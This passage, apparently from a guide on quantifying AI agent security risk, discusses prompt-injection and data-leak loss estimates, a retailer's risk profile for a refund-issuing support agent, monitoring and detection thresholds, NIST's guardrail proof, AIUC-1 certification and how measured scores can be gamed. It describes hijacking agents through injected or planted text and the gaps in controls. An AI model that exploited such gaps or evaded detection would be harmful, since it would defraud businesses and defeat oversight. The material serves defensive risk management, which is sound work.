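| Attack | Minimum, mode and maximum loss | No control | Access control | Redaction | Output filter |
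|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data leak | $5,000; $50,000; $500,000 | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Injection in retrieved text | $1,000; $20,000; $200,000 | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Direct prompt injection | $1,000; $10,000; $150,000 | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
| Divergence | $100; $1,000; $10,000 | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
| Attack generation | $500; $5,000; $100,000 | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
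| Total | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |

The largest figure, $181,223, is close to what a hand calculation gives. The mean loss from a leak is ($5,000 + $50,000 + $500,000) ÷ 3, or $185,000. The estimated success rate without controls is 51 ÷ 52, or 0.98, and $185,000 × 0.98 is $181,300. The mean is 3.7 times the most likely loss of $50,000, so the result depends mostly on the choice of $500,000 as the maximum.

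The small figures are less reliable. Access control and redaction both stopped all 50 leaks, so their expected losses should be identical, at $185,000 ÷ 52, or about $3,560. The published figures of $3,157 and $3,685 differ only because of chance in the simulation. The $3,560 mainly reflects the number of attempts in the test. If 500 attempts had all failed, the same formula would have given about $370.

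Moulton and colleagues then calculated the *return on control*, which is the reduction in expected loss divided by the cost of the control. They assumed every control cost $30,000 and reported returns of 9.83 for access control, 5.97 for redaction and 0.05 for the output filter.

The ranking is plausible for this system, since the access control and redaction acted before the model could read sensitive text, while the filter acted only on the finished answer. However, several features of the study make the dollar figures a poor guide for other organisations. The model was very small, and without controls it gave in to every injection. Current commercial models resist most injections, so a control has less loss to prevent. The attacks were mostly Garak's defaults and were not adapted to the controls. A different set of filter rules might also have worked better.

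The researchers simulated access control by making the sensitive documents unavailable to the service, so neither attackers nor legitimate users could get them. A real system has to decide who may see each document, and it can make mistakes. The study didn't measure such mistakes or how many legitimate questions went unanswered. It is also unclear why removing the documents would stop all 500 direct injections, which don't obviously depend on them.

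The equal costs also affect the ranking. Access control prevented 1.64 times as much loss as redaction, so if redaction cost $30,000 and access control cost more than about $49,300, redaction would have the higher return. An organisation that already has good records of who may see what would probably pay much less for access control than one that has to create them.

The most serious problem is that the study doesn't include how often attacks occur each year. The $313,712 is the total loss from one attempt of each type, but Moulton and colleagues describe the $30,000 as an annualised cost. Dividing the loss by the cost gives a yearly return only if attackers try each type exactly once a year. If they tried each type ten times a year, the return on access control would be about 98. If they tried each type once every ten years, it would be 0.98, and the control would cost slightly more than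 it saved.

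## Using the profile to make decisions, and checking it against incidents

Once the retailer has an expected loss for its support agent, it can decide whether to keep running the agent as it is. For this decision, it needs its main results on one page, next to the limits it has set for them.

### A one-page profile

This page is dated 30 November 2026. It covers the agent with its filter and approval steps turned on, and records the model and prompt versions. Each owner is the person who has to act when a result misses its threshold.

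| Measure | Result (95% interval) | Measured | Threshold | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Control environment* | | | | |
| Permissions unused | 7 of 12 (58%) | August to October | None without a written reason | IT manager |
| Refunds checked against the $200 limit | 7,030 of 7,400 (95%) | August to October | 100% | Payments manager |
| Retrieval requests checked | 96,000 of 120,000 (80%) | August to October | 100% | IT manager |
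| *Model behaviour* | | | | |
| Attack success rate per try | 2.0% (1.1% to 3.6%) | 20 November | 1.4% | Security manager |
| Attacks that disclosed an address | 1.3% (0.4% to 4.7%) | 20 November | 1.7% | Privacy manager |
| Planted documents obeyed | 10% (3% to 30%) | October | 5% | Security manager |
| *Detection* | | | | |
| Detection coverage | 7 of 20 (35%) | November | 80% | Security manager |
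| Recall in exercises | 95% (76% to 99%) | Year to November | 90% | Support manager |
| Time to revoke credentials | 50 minutes | November | 15 minutes | IT manager |
| *Combined* | | | | |
| Expected annual loss from refunds | $70,200 ($38,000 to $128,000) | 30 November | $50,000 | Head of customer service |

The interval for the expected loss reflects only the uncertainty in the success rate. Below the table, the retailer lists three things it did not measure. It assumed it would receive 60 hostile messages a year, it has no estimate of what a disclosed address costs, and it can't inspect the vendor's training data for poisoning. The head of customer service has accepted these gaps in writing.

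### From an acceptable loss to a threshold

Suppose the directors will accept an expected loss of $50,000 a year from stolen refunds. The formula for expected loss then gives a limit for the attack success rate:

highest acceptable success rate = acceptable annual loss ÷ (attempts per year × average loss per success).

The limit is 1.4% with 60 attempts and an average loss of $58,500, which includes hijacks that staff never notice. The retailer has no price for addresses, so their threshold comes from a limit on incidents. If the directors accept one disclosure a year, and all 60 attackers might try for one, the limit is 1 ÷ 60, or 1.7%.

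Other thresholds don't depend on a loss calculation. The retailer wants its $200 limit to cover every refund because an attacker who finds the unprotected route will always use it.

The measured success rate of 2.0% is above the limit of 1.4%, but its interval includes the limit, so the breach isn't certain. The retailer has to decide in advance how to treat such cases. Acting whenever the upper end of the interval is above the limit is better than acting only when the whole interval is, because a team could avoid breaches under the second rule by running small tests with wide intervals. Under the first rule, the owner can clear a breach with a larger test. That rule is strict enough that, in a test of 500 runs, the agent would pass only if no more than one attack succeeded.

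A threshold for one measure is also valid only while the other measures stay the same, so the retailer has to recalculate its thresholds whenever it changes a control.

### What to do after a breach

Eight of the ten results miss their thresholds, and the retailer can't fix everything at once. It can start with the expected loss, and the cheapest way to reduce that is a cap of five refunds an hour. Even if one hijack in 20 still ran unnoticed for 100 hours, the cap would cut the average loss to $9,750 and the expected annual loss to $11,700.

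Under the cap, the limit for the success rate would rise from 1.4% to 8.5%. Staff might notice slower thefts less often, so the retailer should repeat its detection exercises. Recall could fall to about 61% before the expected loss passed $50,000. But if the success rate and recall both reached their new limits, the expected loss would be about $214,000, so the page needs a threshold for the total expected loss as well as for each measure.

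*Adding approval* is more expensive. If managers spent three minutes on each of the agent's 30,000 yearly refunds, at $40 an hour, approval would cost $60,000 a year. If they caught 70% of improper refunds, they would prevent about $49,000 of the $70,200 loss. Approval makes more sense for rare actions whose harm is irreversible, such as exporting order records.

Removing a permission the agent doesn't use has almost no downside. Retesting is the right response when the evidence is weak, as it is for the 20 planted documents. A temporary restriction should stay in place until the new results are available.

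*Switching the agent off* is expensive over a year but cheap in an emergency. Paying staff to spend three minutes answering each of the 600,000 messages would cost $1.2 million a year, or about $137 an hour, while a hijack costs up to $6,000 an hour. The support manager should therefore be free to switch the agent off on reasonable suspicion.

### From the support agent to the board

Directors can't read a page like this for every system. They compare technology risks with the company's other risks, from fraud to fires, through *enterprise risk management*. NIST is revising its guidance on connecting technology risk to this process. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), the draft of 22 October 2026, explains how to use risk registers as input to the enterprise risk profile. A *risk register* is a list of risks, usually with the size, owner and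 planned response for each. The draft is for organisations of all sizes and keeps the basic approach of the 2023 edition, which described "rolling up" risks from individual systems to the whole enterprise.

The retailer's security manager would enter the hijacking risk in the IT department's register, and the largest risks in that register would go into the profile that the directors read. The entry might be: "Theft of refunds through the support agent. Expected loss $70,200 a year, against a limit of $50,000. 5.8% chance of losing more than $500,000. Assumes 60 attacks a year. Refund cap due 15 December; head of customer service." Someone who has never heard of prompt injection can act on this entry. The directors' decisions also have to reach the people who manage and test the system, since the tester's 1.4% figure comes from the directors' $50,000 limit.

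Combining entries from several systems can hide a shared weakness. Suppose each of the retailer's five agents had the same expected loss and the same 5.8% chance of losing more than $500,000. Their expected losses add up to $351,000 whether or not they fail together. If they fail independently, there is a 26% chance that at least one will lose more than $500,000, and almost no chance that all five will. If they all use one vendor's model and the same attacks defeat all five, there is a 5.8% chance of losing more than $2.5 million in total. The register should therefore record which systems share a vendor.

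### When to test again

A new model version, tool or data source makes some results on the page out of date. The retailer already has a list of the tests to repeat after each type of change. It should mark the affected results as expired until it has repeated the tests, because a reader will otherwise take an old 2.0% for a current one.

A newly published attack should also lead to a test, even if the retailer's system hasn't changed. In NIST's June 2026 announcement of its mathematical proof, author Apostol Vassilev warns that once hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it elsewhere soon after. The security manager first checks whether the agent has the route the attack uses. If it does, testers try the attack on a copy of the system within a few days, both as published and rewritten for the agent. They then add it to the fixed set, but report the old set's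 results separately so the success rate stays comparable over time.

### What NIST's proof establishes

NIST argues for continual monitoring because it reads the proof as showing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, but the theorem is narrower than that.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, imagines a system that accepts prompts of any length, with a policy that blocks some of them. He argues that there are infinitely many blocked prompts, because an attacker can always make an attack longer by putting harmless words in front of it. He also defines a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only when it comes with a valid proof. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

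1. Choose a number *n*. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Some blocked prompts are therefore beyond the reach of all these programs.
2. If *x* is one of those prompts, the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true.
3. Suppose a checker could verify a statement of this kind. Someone could then write a program that tries every blocked prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
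4. This program consists of a fixed amount of code and the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. (For *n* = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits.) When *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output.

This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify such a statement, although infinitely many of them are true.

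The statement that escapes the checker is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every message, and that filter lets no attack through. Proving that every *useful* filter fails would require a definition of usefulness and a link between program length and the filter's mistakes.

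A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts of limited length. One part of its proof deals with the case where short programs can output every blocked prompt. In that case the statement is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker will accept the statement, but a checker that rejects a false statement hasn't missed anything.

NIST's practical conclusion may still be right, though the better evidence for it comes from experiments such as Gray Swan's competition, in which attackers beat all 13 models. NIST recommends that red teams keep looking for new attacks, and that operators update their guardrails against what the teams find and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. Suppose that developing an attack on the support agent takes 40 hours, worth $4,000. A single hijack now brings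 in $30,000. With the refund cap, faster detection and a lower success rate, it would bring in $3,000, so an attacker who could use the attack only once would lose money.

Neither theorem involves time, the number of attackers or the probability that they succeed, so the proof can't show whether to test every week or every year. The retailer can estimate this from its own costs. Let K be the cost of a full test, *r* the number of new weaknesses a year, and D the extra yearly loss while a weakness remains. If the retailer tests every *t* years, a weakness lasts for half that interval on average, and the total yearly cost is

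K ÷ *t* + *r* × D × *t* ÷ 2.

This is lowest when *t* = √(2K ÷ (*r* × D)). Suppose a test costs $3,000 and, once a year, a change raises the success rate from 2% to 10%. At $30,000 per hijack, D is $144,000, and the best interval is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. If weaknesses appeared four times as often, the best interval would be five weeks. The formula assumes that each test finds the weakness and that the retailer fixes it at once, so it gives only a rough starting point.

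### AIUC-1: certification linked to insurance

A company can also pay someone else to test its agent. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also offers insurance to companies that meet its standard. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

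*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the point of view of Schellman, the first accredited auditor. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's safeguards and help close them. AIUC then attacks the agent, testing for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe use of tools, false statements and harmful output. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says that auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of adversarial prompts. BSI, a certification body, also audits governance, policies and operational controls for the scheme (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

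Audits take place once a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' body (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). Their joint product combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2 is a widely used report on a service company's general controls, and it doesn't cover risks specific to agents.

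The insurance is meant to pay when an agent causes harm. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, gives the examples of an agent that exposes customers' personal information and one that misquotes tax rules. A retailer might insure against a chatbot that misinforms customers about returns, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025). That would suit the returns-policy assistant. The support agent's largest measured loss is theft of the retailer's own money, so the retailer should ask whether a policy covers theft by a stranger who hijacks the agent, including losses in the hours before anyone notices.

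Little of the evidence behind the certificates is public. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced that it was the first company to have an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The announcement doesn't give the number of tests the agents failed, the name of the insurer or the limit of the policy. Neither the announcement nor Sigman's account includes claims data, which outsiders would need to judge whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

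In support of the scheme, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that insurance gives companies a financial reason to reduce risk, much as drivers get better rates for cars with airbags. Insurers have also created standards before. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical appliances, grew out of the insurance industry. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that auditors chosen by developers of the most advanced models have a conflict of interest, whereas insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

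The main objection is that AIUC has too many roles. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company under review chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. The Star reports that AIUC works with large insurance companies to provide the policies, so a buyer should ask what share of each loss AIUC bears. AIUC also helps companies fix their agents before it tests them, which gives it a reason to find that the fixes worked.

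Other objections concern the cover itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that existing policies cover some agent risks without pricing them, while a growing number exclude them. Many agents also depend on a few model providers, so a failure at one of them could lead to claims from many customers at once. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told S&P Global that insurers are already paying claims for AI risks they don't understand, but Testudo gains if companies conclude that they need separate cover.

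An AIUC-1 certificate is reasonable evidence that someone attacked a particular agent. The buyer has to check that this agent matches the one it will use, with the same tools, model version and data. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, which leaves at least a quarter of the work to the customer. For the retailer, that work would probably include the refund tool.

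### Does measured risk predict harm?

All these measures assume that a system with worse results will suffer more harm, but a list OWASP published in August 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. Practitioners again chose prompt injection as the greatest risk in applications built on language models, but *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's project team collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave this data about 25% of the weight in the ranking, according to Cyber Security News. Practitioners' votes received the other 75%, so the ranking mostly reflects their concerns.

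OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. Attackers might also be rare, or victims might not notice or report the attacks. Some injections may be in the database under another name. If an injected email makes an agent leak customer records, the victim may report a data leak without ever finding the email. These explanations lead to different predictions:

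| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Defences work | Filters catch many attempts, and poorly defended agents suffer often |
| Attackers are rare | Filters catch few attempts, and even poorly defended agents rarely suffer |
| Victims miss or don't report attacks | Random audits find hijacks that nobody had recorded |

The retailer can't distinguish between them by counting incidents. It could learn more by running a decoy, a copy of its agent with invented customers, no filter and a public email address. If the decoy attracted the assumed 60 attacks a year and 10% succeeded, the retailer should see about six hijacks a year. The chance of seeing none would be about 0.25%, so a year without hijacks would be strong evidence that such attacks on the decoy are rarer than assumed. It would be weaker evidence about the real agent, because the decoy lacks the real agent's famous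 name and real money.

The retailer can test its profile against its own incidents, but only slowly. It expects 1.2 hijacks a year. If that estimate is right, the retailer has a 30% chance of a year with none and only about a 3% chance of a year with four or more, so four or more would be a good reason to revise the estimate upwards. To revise it downwards with similar confidence, the retailer would need about two and a half years without a hijack, and would have to be sure that it would have noticed one.

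Pooled records from many companies could answer the question sooner. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes collecting incident data and cites the Closed Claims Project as a precedent. But even a large set of claims can make a useless control look effective. In this invented example, an insurer has 2,000 customers, half of which require approval for their agents' payments.

| | With approval | Without approval |
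|---|---|---|
| Companies with a security team | 8 claims from 800 (1%) | 2 claims from 200 (1%) |
| Companies without one | 10 claims from 200 (5%) | 40 claims from 800 (5%) |
| All companies | 18 claims from 1,000 (1.8%) | 42 claims from 1,000 (4.2%) |

Approval makes no difference to the number of claims in the top two rows. It appears to more than halve the number in the bottom row because companies with a security team have fewer claims and are also more likely to require approval.

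Breach surveys can also mislead if they question only victims. Suppose 90% of companies whose agents were hijacked had no access checks. That would suggest a link between missing checks and hijacking if only 40% of other companies lacked them, but not if 90% did too.

An insurer could estimate the effect of a control by comparing how claims change at companies that adopt it with how they change at similar companies that don't. It would be better to choose at random which customers must adopt the control first. Either study would have to be large. A randomised study would need about 3,820 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2% in the share of companies that claim each year.

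Until such results exist for a control, the retailer has to judge it by how it works. The retailer can be confident that a refund cap limits theft, because the payment service enforces the cap and the arithmetic is simple. It should be less confident that a higher maturity level or a better risk score will prevent losses.

### When a measure becomes a target

Thresholds give people a reason to improve the numbers, and in every family of measures, the easiest way to do that may leave the risk unchanged.

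The IT manager has to reduce the share of the agent's permissions that go unused. A scheduled script that makes the agent use each permission once a quarter would cut that share from 58% to zero, but someone who hijacked the agent could still use every permission.

The security manager has to get the model's attack success rate below 1.4%. Adding 500 runs of old attacks that always fail would meet this target by lowering the rate from 2.0% (ten successes in 500 runs) to 1.0% (ten in 1,000).

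If staff wait to record that an attack is confirmed until they are ready to shut off the payment service, the recorded time to contain falls from an hour to a few minutes. The recorded time to detect rises by the same amount, so the thief still has five hours in total.

The retailer can prevent some of this by keeping the people who have to meet a threshold away from the test. An auditor outside the security team could choose the attacks and keep a fifth of them secret. If the known attacks succeeded less often but the secret ones didn't, the team would have improved its score without making the agent safer. The auditor could also report the time from the start of an attack to its containment, and count a permission as used only when it served a customer.
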